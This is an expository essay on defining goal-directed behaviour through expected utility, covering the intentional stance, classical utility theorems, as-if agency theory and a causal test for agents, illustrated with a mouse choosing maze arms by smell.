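# Goal-directed behaviour as expected-utility choice: when it is present, when it is absent, and what it requires

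## Goals, expected utility and environments: the basic ideas

Behaviour is teleological, or goal-directed, when a system chooses its actions for their expected consequences. A person who leaves the house early to catch a train behaves this way, but a stone rolling to the bottom of a hill does not. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists have all tried to define this difference. The usual way to make it precise is with expected utility, which scores each action by the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. Many things that seem to pursue goals, such as bacteria, thermostats, firms and computer programs, have no plan or feeling of wanting that anyone can inspect, so we have to judge whether they are goal-directed largely by what they do.

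### Acting for an end

According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends or purposes of things. "The mouse turned left to get the cheese" is such an explanation, and it explains the turn by something that happens after it. Read literally, it would require the later event to cause the earlier one, but causes do not work backwards in time. The mouse may also fail to get the cheese. If the cheese was on the right, the mouse still turned left to get it, but a meal that never took place cannot have caused the turn. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama make the possibility of failure a condition on teleological explanation in general, so that describing a system as having goals means allowing that it might not reach them.

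We can solve this problem by separating the result from the expectation of it. Before the mouse turns, it is already in some state, such as a memory of earlier visits, that favours the left arm as the way to cheese. This state can cause the turn in the ordinary way. The actual cheese, if there is any, comes later and does not explain the turn. Failure is no longer puzzling either, because a mistaken expectation can cause the turn just as a correct one can.

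People have disagreed about what the earlier state has to be. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the twentieth-century debate, in which the biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program guides each goal-directed process. On his view, a salmon swims to the stream where it hatched because, before the journey begins, it already carries instructions that encode this endpoint. Others said that the cause is an agent's intention to bring the goal about. The philosopher Ernest Nagel granted that this avoids backward causation but objected that it leaves out machines and organisms that have no intentions or beliefs. He preferred to look for goal-directedness in how a system is organised, particularly in its capacity to reach the same endpoint from different starting points and despite disturbances. The expected-utility account requires only that something present before the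 act serves as an expectation, whatever it is made of.

### From target-seeking torpedoes to the intentional stance

The modern discussion starts with a short wartime essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer: Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, as Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. On the authors' diagnosis, teleology had fallen into discredit chiefly because people had defined it to include a cause later than its effect, and scientists who rightly threw out the backward cause had thrown out purpose along with it. The three wanted purpose back. A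 torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism had it, in their view. A clock did not, because its movement tends towards no particular final condition, and neither did a gun, which somebody can just as well fire at random. (They kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that feedback from the goal corrects on the way, which is narrower than the present use.)

The weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted", which doesn't specify who interprets the behaviour or on what grounds. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded the vagueness and responded by appealing to voluntary action. A person who lifts a glass of water chooses that purpose and doesn't have to direct each muscle separately. This is a reasonable answer for people, but it helps little with machines such as torpedoes.

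From the 1970s on, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made interpretation central to the theory. His intentional stance is a strategy for prediction. An observer treats an object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its needs, and then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. The observer can instead predict from the laws of physics and the object's makeup, which is the physical stance, or from what the object is for, which is the design stance. Adopting the intentional stance is justified if the stance predicts well.

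Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's cases in *Agents and Devices*. The first is a thrown stone. Newton's laws explain why it travels in a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. The second is a thermostat, for which a mechanical description ("if it is colder than the setting, start heating") and a goal-based one ("keep the temperature close to the setting") are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, and their example is the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. A mechanical description of that network is mostly an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at go" fits in one line.

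Critics of Dennett have objected that it matters whether anything is going on inside a system. Stephen Stich added that people often hold irrational beliefs, which a method that assumes rationality is poorly suited to predict. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, avoid the first objection by studying as-if agents, which are systems that behave as an agent with given goals and beliefs would, whatever goes on inside them. Someone who denies that a thermostat is truly an agent may still want to know in what sense it acts like one.

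### Actions, observations, policies

To make these ideas exact, theorists separate the agent from its environment, which is everything outside it. The environment provides the agent's observations and determines the outcomes of its actions. The chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* applies this framework to agents ranging from thermostats to whole societies. It leaves the modeller to decide whether a given agent has goals, since modelling a dog as wanting things, for example, is useful only for some purposes.

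A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history of observations. It may be deterministic, with one action certain after every history, or partly random. In the formalism of Orseau and colleagues, the environment takes in actions and gives out observations, again with probabilities that depend on the past. McGregor and colleagues make the restriction to the past explicit by requiring the system's output at any step to be independent of later inputs. The mathematics therefore excludes backward causation, although the word "goal" may suggest it.

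Unlike a record of behaviour, a policy also covers histories that never occur, so it specifies what the mouse would have done if the smell had come from the other side. Somebody who watches a system for an afternoon sees only a sample from its policy and must guess the rest.

The last two ingredients concern value. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, higher ones to those the agent is said to pursue. The numbers need not stand for money, pleasure or self-interest. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

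EU(a) = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes that action a might have. The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works this out for someone who has found a mushroom and is 80% confident that it is edible and not a death cap. A good meal has utility +1, staying hungry −1 and death −100. Eating then has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and not eating has −1. The finder should leave the mushroom alone, even though the likeliest result of eating it is a good meal. "Expected" is a slightly unfortunate word here, because nobody who eats the mushroom expects to come away with −19.2 of anything. It means a weighted average, in the sense in which the expected roll of a die is 3.5.

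In expected utility theory, the rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two uses of this rule, as advice about how people should decide and as a description of how they do. Judging whether a system is goal-directed is closer to the second use, because it means checking whether the rule fits the system's behaviour.

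### A mouse in a maze

Examples with a mouse and cheese are common in this literature. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse on ice that sometimes slips the wrong way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) includes one that can smell which direction the cheese is in. Most of what follows uses a similar example that is simple enough to compute by hand.

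A mouse stands at the fork of a maze with two arms. One arm holds cheese, and it is equally likely to be the left or the right. Before the mouse moves, it notices a smell from one side, and 90% of the time the smell comes from the arm with the cheese. Cheese has utility 1 and no cheese has utility 0, so the expected utility of choosing an arm is the probability that the mouse finds cheese there.

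Suppose that the smell comes from the left. There are two ways for this to happen: the cheese is on the left and the smell is accurate (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), or the cheese is on the right and the smell misleads (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The probability that the cheese is on the left, given the smell, is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Going left therefore has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and going right has 0.1. The same holds with the sides exchanged. The mouse has only four deterministic policies:

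| Policy | Smell on the left | Smell on the right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell | go left | go right | 0.9 |
| Always go left | go left | go left | 0.5 |
| Always go right | go right | go right | 0.5 |
| Go against the smell | go right | go left | 0.1 |

Everything else the mouse might do is a mixture of always following the smell and always going against it. If it follows the smell with probability q and goes against it otherwise, its expected utility is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. A mouse that ignores the smell and tosses a coin (q = 0.5) gets 0.5, and one that follows the smell four times in five (q = 0.8) gets 0.74.

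Even with the best policy, the mouse finds no cheese on one visit in ten. Its turn on that visit is still as sensible and as much aimed at cheese as on the other nine.

### What the classical theorems prove, and for whom

The utility of 1 for cheese was arbitrary. Two famous results seem to show where utilities come from, or even that every sensible agent must have them.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the older theorem in the 1940s. They considered an agent with preferences between lotteries, which yield given outcomes with given probabilities. The preferences must satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good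 to it as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers. As abramdemski states in *VNM Theorem*, if the preferences satisfy these axioms, some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

The continuity axiom shows how the numbers arise. Suppose the mouse could also get a crumb, and is indifferent between a certain crumb and a lottery with a 40% chance of the whole cheese and a 60% chance of nothing. If cheese has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the crumb must have utility 0.4. Choosing 1 and 0 only sets the scale, like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any other pair that gives cheese the higher number would produce the same ranking of lotteries.

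In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that the probabilities are given. In his theory the agent has preferences between acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. We can therefore infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences. For example, an agent that prefers "cheese if it rains" to "cheese if it stays dry" must think rain is more likely than dry weather. From a longer list of axioms, Savage derived a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility.

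Neither theorem shows that the agent calculates anything. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers merely act as if they maximised expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* leave open that some other formula might better match the psychology of an agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, although they also suggest that expected utility best explains such an agent's preferences.

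A bigger obstacle for someone watching a mouse is that both theorems start from preferences, which an observer of behaviour does not have. McGregor and colleagues make this point when they compare their own work with the classical results. An observer can infer what an agent wants from its choices only by knowing what it believes, and vice versa. A mouse that always goes against the smell may want the cheese and wrongly believe that the smell marks the empty arm nine times in ten. Or it may be right about the smell and want to avoid cheese, with utility 1 for no cheese and 0 for cheese. In both cases its policy has expected utility 0.9 by the mouse's own beliefs and utilities, which is the best it can do, and the turns are the same, so an observer cannot tell the two cases apart by watching them. The classical theorems fix utilities up to a change of scale, but an observer who starts from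 behaviour can end up with attributions that have very little in common.

### Three readings of "chosen for"

Under the working definition, behaviour is goal-directed when the system's actions are chosen for their expected utility. The formula above defines "expected utility" exactly but leaves "chosen for" undefined, and most of the disagreement is about that phrase. Someone who watches a mouse follow the smell on repeated visits and asks whether it does so *for* the cheese might be asking any of three things.

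One test is whether the behaviour would be optimal for some goal and some belief. McGregor and colleagues use this test. In their simplified theory, the goal is an event, and the agent acts as though to make that event as probable as possible. The mouse example is similar, because utilities of 1 and 0 make the mouse's score equal to the probability of cheese. The smell-following mouse passes the test, since no policy gives it a score above 0.9. But the test is lenient, because every behaviour is optimal for some goal and some belief.

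Another is whether the behaviour would change if its consequences changed. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent acts as it does because it "expects" a certain outcome, and would therefore adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects and it could learn of this. An experimenter could test the mouse by rearranging the maze so that the smell marks the wrong arm 90% of the time, and giving the mouse many visits to learn this. Going against the smell now has expected utility 0.9. A mouse that turns to get cheese should switch, while one with a fixed reflex will keep following the smell and eat on one visit in ten.

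The remaining possibility, and the closest to Dennett's view, is to ask whether a utility function predicts the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device from how well each kind of description accounts for its actions. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, perhaps imperfectly, than by guessing at random. On this approach, goal-directedness is a matter of degree. The careless mouse, which follows the smell four times in five, is less predictable than the perfect one, but we can still predict it better by assuming that it is after cheese than by guessing at random.

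These three ideas are distinct. The reflex mouse always follows the smell, so in the original maze its behaviour is optimal for cheese and the cheese utility predicts it perfectly. It fails only when the experimenter changes the consequences. Suppose instead that the careless mouse learns, and goes against the smell four times in five once the smell starts to mislead. It responds to consequences and is fairly predictable, but it was never optimal for cheese, because its expected utility is 0.74 when 0.9 is attainable.

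The answers to three questions depend on what "goal-directed" means. The first is whether goal-directed behaviour must be optimal. If it means behaviour "chosen for" a goal, in the sense of being optimal for some goal, then it must be optimal, at least for that goal. If it means behaviour that adapts or is predictable, then it need not be, since a mouse can do either while making plenty of mistakes.

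Accounts differ on whether the same behaviour can be goal-directed in one environment and not in another. If both arms of the maze contain cheese, the mouse may follow the smell exactly as before, although its turns no longer affect what it eats. McGregor and colleagues leave the true environment out of their theory, so they would judge its behaviour the same way in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues hold that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot influence.

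An agent can act optimally without first sensing its surroundings. Suppose the experimenter blocks the mouse's nose and puts the cheese in the left arm on nine visits out of ten. A mouse that always goes left, without observing anything before it moves, now does as well as the smell-follower did. Its policy is optimal, and the cheese utility predicts it. But if the experimenter moves the cheese to the right arm, the mouse can respond only if it can somehow detect the change.

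## First view: behaviour that would be optimal for some goal and belief

On the most lenient of the three tests, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour would be the best possible given some goal and some belief about the world. Simon McGregor proposed this approach, called as-if agency, in papers from 2016 and 2017, and later worked it out mathematically with timorl and Nathaniel Virgo. It requires no information about the inside of the system. It leads to exact theorems about how behaviour relates to goals and beliefs, one of which is the main reason to doubt that the test separates agents from anything else.

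### Why a thermostat need not be a "true" agent

Some writers on artificial intelligence count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents. Others, including the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, have objected that a thermostat behaves like an agent in some ways without being one. McGregor and colleagues leave this dispute open and start from a definition in McGregor's 2017 paper, which makes agency relative to a theory of rationality and parameters such as a goal and a set of beliefs. A system is an as-if agent with respect to a theory and parameters if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that the theory prescribes for those parameters.

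A thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed on this view because it would be optimal given the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and the belief that the heater warms the room. Someone who agrees with Dretske can accept this and still deny that the thermostat is an agent. McGregor and colleagues see similarities between this old dispute and current arguments about whether large language models are agents, and their definition lets us postpone that question too.

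Another reason to set the question aside is that, on this view, describing a robot by its mechanism is compatible with describing it by what it is trying to do. An engineer who opens the robot and finds a table of fixed responses has learned how it produces its behaviour, but that behaviour may still be exactly what someone who wanted an apple would do. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, treat "agent" and "device" as competing hypotheses.

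In 2021 Virgo, Martin Biehl and McGregor added a requirement of consistency over time. If we treat a system as holding certain beliefs now, we should be able to treat it as holding suitably revised beliefs after it receives new information. Without this requirement, an observer could make up a new goal and a new belief for every movement. They interpreted the system's internal states, while the later theory keeps the requirement but is based only on behaviour.

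### Policies as transducers

A theorist might study a robot that somebody else built for a purpose she doesn't know. The robot has a finite set of actions and a finite set of sensor readings, and time passes in steps. She knows its whole policy, including what it would do after readings it has never received. She wants to know which goals and beliefs would make this policy the best one to follow.

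*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the formal definitions and proofs. It represents a policy as a transducer, which consists of a probability for each output the system might produce now, and a rule that gives a new transducer for the next step, depending on which output the system produced and which input it then received. The definition is circular, because it describes each transducer in terms of further transducers and never reaches a simplest one. Mathematicians handle such endless objects with coinduction, the counterpart of the induction they use for finite ones.

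A transducer produces its first output before it receives any input, so our mouse needs a first step in which it waits at the fork while the smell reaches it. If the smell comes from the left, the smell-following mouse becomes a transducer that is certain to go left. The careless mouse, which follows the smell four times in five, becomes one that goes left with probability 0.8 and right with 0.2. McGregor and colleagues call this change evolution. Two animals with different brains count as the same transducer if they would respond with the same probabilities to every possible history.

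### An environment with a hidden success signal

The other half of the theory is the teleo-environment, which is also a transducer. It takes in the system's actions and outputs sensor readings. At each step it also outputs either "success" or "nothing", a signal the system never receives. "Nothing" means only that success did not occur at that step, not that the system failed.

For the mouse, we can build a teleo-environment that puts the cheese on a random side, sends out a smell that indicates the correct side nine times in ten, and signals success once if the mouse then turns towards the cheese. Since a real mouse can taste cheese, the theorist may include the taste among the sensor readings, but the mouse never observes the success signal itself. This lets the theory cover goals that an agent cannot check, such as those of someone who writes a will and wants things to happen that she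 will never observe.

The score of a policy π in a teleo-environment ε is the probability that success comes at least once:

S(π, ε) = Σ P(the first success comes at step n)

where the sum runs over all steps n. A policy is optimal for ε if no other policy has a higher score. Following the smell scores 0.9 in the mouse's teleo-environment, and no other policy does as well.

McGregor and colleagues distinguish this from utility theory and call it a simplified model of rationality. Mathematically, though, it is a special case of expected utility, with utility 1 for every history that contains a success and 0 for all others.

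This scheme can also accommodate goals that come in degrees. If the mouse values a crumb at 0.4 of a cheese, the theorist can let the success signal occur with probability 0.4 when the mouse gets a crumb. This works less well when rewards accumulate. With two crumbs, each carrying its own 0.4 chance, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, while two rewards of 0.4 would add up to 0.8. McGregor and colleagues leave reward maximisation, the more usual set-up in artificial intelligence, for future work.

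A teleo-environment contains both a goal and a belief. If a policy is optimal for ε, the theorist may say that the system believes the world works as ε does and wants the success signal to come. This test doesn't depend on whether the world really works that way. In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour and usually take the environment as known. Here the theorist must infer both the goal and the belief from behaviour alone, so she has much more freedom in choosing them.

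### Updating on not having succeeded

Suppose that the theorist has found a teleo-environment for which the policy is optimal. The system then acts and receives a sensor reading, and she wants to know what it now believes. McGregor and colleagues prove that the evolved policy is optimal for the teleo-environment she gets by updating on the action, the reading and the assumption that success has not yet occurred. The usual Bayesian update would include only the action and the reading.

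The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, given no success so far, another continuation would do better from this point. Then the system could follow its old policy, switch to the better continuation if it reached this point, and score higher overall. But the old policy was optimal, so no better continuation exists. This is a version of Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, according to which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the situation it starts from. The argument assumes that the system could follow the combination of old policy and new continuation, which may be false if its memory is limited.

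It seems strange to update on something the system has not observed and that may be false. McGregor and colleagues explain it with an example. At the first step, one of two things happens. With probability 0.9 the system succeeds and enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. With probability 0.1 it does not succeed and enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. Its sensors do not distinguish X from Y. If the right action always works, the possibilities are these:

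| Second action | In X (probability 0.9) | In Y (probability 0.1) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds a second time | never succeeds | 0.9 |
| B | has already succeeded once | succeeds for the first time | 1 |

The system should choose B, although it is probably in X. In X, its goal has already been met, and its next action cannot change that. Its action affects the outcome only in Y, so it acts as if it were certain to be in Y. A stranded sailor who has sent a distress call and heard no answer may reason the same way. If the call got through, help is coming anyway, so she plans for the case in which it didn't.

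Ordinary updating would leave the belief in X at 0.9, because the sensors say nothing either way. A system that held this belief and simply tried to succeed from now on would choose A. A system that wanted as many successes as possible would choose A as well, for an average of 1.8 successes against 1 with B. The added assumption follows from the goal of succeeding at least once, and for this reason McGregor and colleagues call the procedure value-laden filtering. ("Filtering" is the statistical term for keeping track of something that changes by updating at each step.)

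The companion paper describes a case in which ordinary updating would lead a system to abandon an optimal policy. There are two buttons, 0 and 1, and success comes with probability 3/4 at each step. Until the first success, pressing 1 makes success impossible at every later step. After the first success, the rule changes and pressing 0 has this effect instead. Always pressing 0 is optimal because it is certain to succeed eventually. After the first step, however, a system that updated in the ordinary way would assign probability 3/4 to the rule having changed. The wrong button affects only later steps, so even the wrong policy has a 3/4 chance of success. The system would therefore give always pressing 0 a score of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16, and always pressing 1 a score of 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 15/16. It would switch to 1, and if the first step had not in fact brought a success, it would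 then have a 1/4 chance of never succeeding.

The theorist can avoid the odd assumption by changing the goal. McGregor and colleagues show how to convert any teleo-environment into one in which success comes at most once, without changing the score of any policy. In the converted version of the example, nothing the system does in X brings success. The system can keep its belief of 0.9 in X and still choose B, because B is the only action that can bring success.

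We now have two accounts of the same choice. The system may be sure that it is in Y, or it may think that it is probably in X but have nothing left to gain there. Both accounts fit its behaviour equally well, and they would fit anything it did later equally well too.

### Every policy is optimal for something

Every system counts as an as-if agent, so as-if agents are not a special class with a recognisable kind of behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show this with the doom environment, a teleo-environment in which success never comes. Every policy scores 0 in it, so every policy is optimal, and any system counts as an agent that believes it cannot succeed.

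To exclude such cases, we can require that the policy be the only optimal one. The theorist could then work out from the goal and belief exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy meets this stricter condition for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

Random policies fail because each is a mixture of other policies. The careless mouse is a mixture of always following the smell, with weight 0.8, and always going against it, with weight 0.2. In any teleo-environment, the mouse's score is the weighted average of the two policies' scores, so at least one of them scores at least as high as the mouse.

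On this test, the careless mouse is optimal only if both policies in its mixture are optimal, since otherwise its average score would fall below the best. We can therefore say that it wants the cheese only if we also say that it thinks the smell is no guide to where the cheese is, so that every policy scores 0.5. The test rules out the description most people would give, that the mouse wants cheese, trusts its nose and sometimes slips.

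For deterministic policies, McGregor and colleagues build a suitable teleo-environment directly. As long as the system has followed the policy, the environment gives a random sensor reading at each step and signals success with probability 3/4. After a single departure, the environment becomes the doom environment. A system that follows the policy fails for the first five steps with probability (1/4)^5, about one in a thousand, and eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system with any other policy has some chance of departing before its first success and then never succeeding. For instance, a system that departs at the first step with probability 0.2 fails forever with probability at least 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

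Both random elements matter. If success were certain by some step, what the system did afterwards would not affect the outcome, and many policies would tie. If some reading never came up, the system's response to it would make no difference either.

So the mouse that always goes left and the mouse that always goes against the smell are each uniquely optimal for some goal and belief. So is a rock, if we count rolling away as something it might have done, because it acts like an agent that believes any movement would make it fail at its goal. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as in a sense a "no-go theorem", which challenges attempts to detect agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

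### The objection that nothing is excluded

If every system passes the test, we learn nothing about a system from its passing. The same problem affects a well-known argument from coherence, which people have used to predict that sufficiently intelligent machines will pursue goals. According to this argument, an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of exchanges that leaves it with what it had at the start. A competent agent would not let itself be exploited like this, so its choices must fit some utility function, and it must therefore be pursuing a goal.

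The last step does not follow. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each action the policy prescribes given the history so far, and 0 to every other action. The policy then gets the highest possible utility at every step. A robot that only twitches maximises utility in this sense, and nobody can exploit it by offering it trades. But it is not trying to twitch. If it wanted to twitch as much as possible, it would maintain its motors and secure a supply of electricity. Instead, it will twitch until its battery runs down. Both kinds of robot maximise some utility function, so the existence of such a function cannot distinguish them.

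An agent that goes round in circles shows where the trouble comes from. It moves between three places, A, B and C. From A it always goes to B, from B to C and from C back to A, although it could stay where it is. If each move shows that it prefers the new place to the old one, we need

U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C)

and no three numbers satisfy this. We might give all three places the same utility, which would make moving permissible but staying equally good. If each move costs a penny and the agent cares at all about money, even this fails, because it should then stay put.

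But utility can depend on the whole history, not just on where the agent is now. We can give utility 1 to every history in which A is always followed by B, B by C and C by A, with the pennies paid, and 0 to every other history. The agent then gets the highest possible utility by going in circles. This kind of description is sometimes reasonable. A child who pays for a carousel ride also ends up where she started with less money, but she has made no mistake, because she wanted the ride. Whether going in circles is a failure therefore depends on what we allow the agent to care about, and if we allow it to care about anything, no behaviour counts as a failure.

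### Many correct attributions

McGregor and colleagues accept one part of the problem, that several attributions of goals and beliefs can fit the same system, and consider it a strength of their theory. They follow Dennett in treating attribution as a stance that an observer can choose whether to apply. Because several attributions fit, the observer can also choose how to apply it. They contrast this with work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that researchers now apply to physical systems in general. Researchers in that field tend to look for a single privileged set of beliefs, tied to the environment in which the system actually or typically lives.

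This is a good reply to the complaint that the theorist cannot find *the* goal of the mouse, but a weaker one to the complaint that everything has a goal. The theory still has some content, because a particular attribution may fit very few policies even though every policy fits some attribution. For example, if we say that the mouse wants the cheese and believes the smell is right nine times in ten, we rule out every policy but one. But the theorist sees the policy first and may then choose an attribution to fit it.

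The testing environment is the extreme case of this freedom. Describing it requires a complete copy of the policy, to specify which actions count as departures. Someone who already has that copy learns nothing more about what the system will do from being told that it "believes" it must act this way.

### Restricting what the utilities are about

The other main reply is to limit what can have utility. According to *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the complaint that anything maximises some utility function usually rests on a misunderstanding of coherence. The question is whether we can model the system as maximising utility over some specific kind of thing. In the essay's theorem, utility depends only on the final state, and the theorem is most informative about agents that act early to influence a much later state.

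This restriction excludes some behaviour. Suppose a mouse can reach either cheese or a crumb from each of two forks, and knows where every path leads. At the first fork it takes the path to the cheese, and at the second the path to the crumb. If all that matters is what the mouse ends up with, the first choice requires cheese to have the higher utility and the second requires the crumb to have it. Both choices can be optimal only if the mouse is indifferent between the two. If we also allow rewards along the way, the restriction no longer excludes any behaviour, because we can reward whatever the mouse does at each step by enough to outweigh anything that might come later.

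The restriction leaves out some real goals, because they are about more than the final state. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot would not be satisfied if a helicopter put her down in the same place. The child on the carousel has no goal at all if only her final position counts. We could include how the person got there in the description of the state, but the more of the past we include, the closer we come to utilities over whole histories, which rule out no behaviour.

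The restriction also does little unless we limit beliefs. A theorist who may attribute any belief can say that the mouse believes a hidden lamp will go out for good as soon as the mouse departs from its routine, and that it wants the lamp to be on at the end. This goal concerns only the final state of the supposed world, yet any routine would be optimal given that goal and belief. To exclude this explanation, we need some reason to prefer beliefs that resemble the mouse's actual surroundings, or at least beliefs that we did not invent to fit its behaviour. The as-if theory provides no such reason, because it leaves out the actual surroundings.

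### No ranking of better and worse attributions

Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and often more productive than describing their physics. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can identify which goals and beliefs are consistent with a policy, but not which of them are more natural or useful. They doubt that it would often, if ever, be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does.

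McGregor and colleagues also concede that their theory ignores the form a belief takes. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs are about the same state of the jar. The theory treats a belief only as something behaviour can be consistent with, so it cannot capture this difference. The difference may still show in behaviour, because someone who has to work out the square will take longer to answer than someone who already knows it, and will sometimes get it wrong. They expect that explaining such delays and errors would need considerable extra machinery.

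They suspect that bounded rationality, the study of how agents decide with limited memory and computation, can provide the missing ranking, but they have only begun to work on it. Others would rank attributions by how simple they are or how well they predict. Until we adopt such a standard, we can explain a mouse following the smell of cheese equally well by saying "it wants the cheese" or "it believes that all is lost unless it turns exactly as it does."

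## Second view: behaviour that would change if its consequences changed

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition lets them distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese from one that believes all is lost unless it follows the smell, though the two may behave identically until the smell stops leading to the cheese.

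The definition is based on the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets its price where it expects the most profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew this, it would probably choose a different price. A firm that doesn't know about the change will keep its price the same however much it cares about profit, so the definition only makes sense for changes that the system can find out about.

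### Observing a turn and forcing one

We can describe the maze with five variables: which arm holds the cheese, which side the smell comes from, which way the mouse turns, whether it finds the cheese, and what it gains. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second:

cheese location → smell → turn → finding the cheese → gain

One more arrow runs from the cheese location straight to finding the cheese, because the turn alone does not settle whether the mouse eats.

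An intervention sets a variable from outside, whatever normally causes it. This differs from merely seeing the variable take that value. If we see the smell-following mouse go left, the probability that the cheese is on the left is 0.9, because the smell probably came from there. If the experimenter picks the mouse up and puts it in the left arm, the probability is only 0.5, because the experimenter's choice has nothing to do with the smell. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

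P(cheese on left | turn left) = 0.9

P(cheese on left | do(turn left)) = 0.5

The experimenter can learn what the mouse's turns lead to by carrying it through the maze, but not why the mouse makes them. To learn why, she has to change what the turns lead to and see whether the mouse changes how it chooses them.

### Treating rules as variables

Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which represents how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The smell's mechanism is that it marks the correct arm nine times in ten. The turn's mechanism is the mouse's policy. We can then intervene on one mechanism and check whether another changes.

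An agent's policy depends on the other mechanisms around it, so it can change when they change. Agents therefore violate an assumption made by many researchers who study causes, that a mechanism stays the same when others change. The assumption does hold for the effect of altitude on temperature, which follows the same physical law in every country, however much the mountains differ.

An arrow from the gain's mechanism to the mouse's policy makes sense if we think of many visits, even though it seems to run backwards in time because the mouse turns before it gains anything. The experimenter changes the rule for all the visits, the mouse notices the effect on early ones, and its policy on later ones changes. If we leave out the early visits and merge each mechanism with its later copies, an arrow from the gain's mechanism to the policy remains. But the mouse has no chance to adapt to a change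 on a single visit.

"Policy" here means the mouse's rule for one visit. In a wider sense, the learning mouse follows one policy all its life, which includes something like "if the smell has misled you often enough, go against it". So what counts as a change of policy depends on where we draw the line between learning and acting.

### Finding decisions and utilities

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that uses the mechanisms to identify which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its utilities, without being told in advance where the agent is.

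1. Take two variables, ordinary ones or mechanisms, and hold all the others fixed. Change one and see whether the other responds. If it does so under any setting of the rest, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, check whether the response is to something valued for itself. Cut the variable whose rule changed off from everything further down the line. If the response persists, the variable matters in its own right and not only as a means.
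3. Check whether the response is for the sake of consequences. Cut the responding variable off from everything that it affects. An agent should now stop responding, because nothing it does makes a difference.
4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the variable whose rule responds a decision and the variable whose rule changed a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

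In the maze, the experimenter can make the following changes, each on every visit. The middle columns give expected utilities.

| Change | Follow the smell | Best other policy | What a learning mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 (always one side) | follows the smell |
| Smell marks the empty arm nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 (go against it) | goes against it |
| Cheese is on the left 95% of the time | 0.9 | 0.95 (always left) | always goes left |
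| Ice makes the mouse slip into the other arm three times in four | 0.3 | 0.7 (go against it) | goes against it |
| Cheese is bitter and worth −1 | −0.9 | −0.1 (go against it) | goes against it |
| Bitter cheese in both arms | −1 | −1 (any) | keeps its policy |

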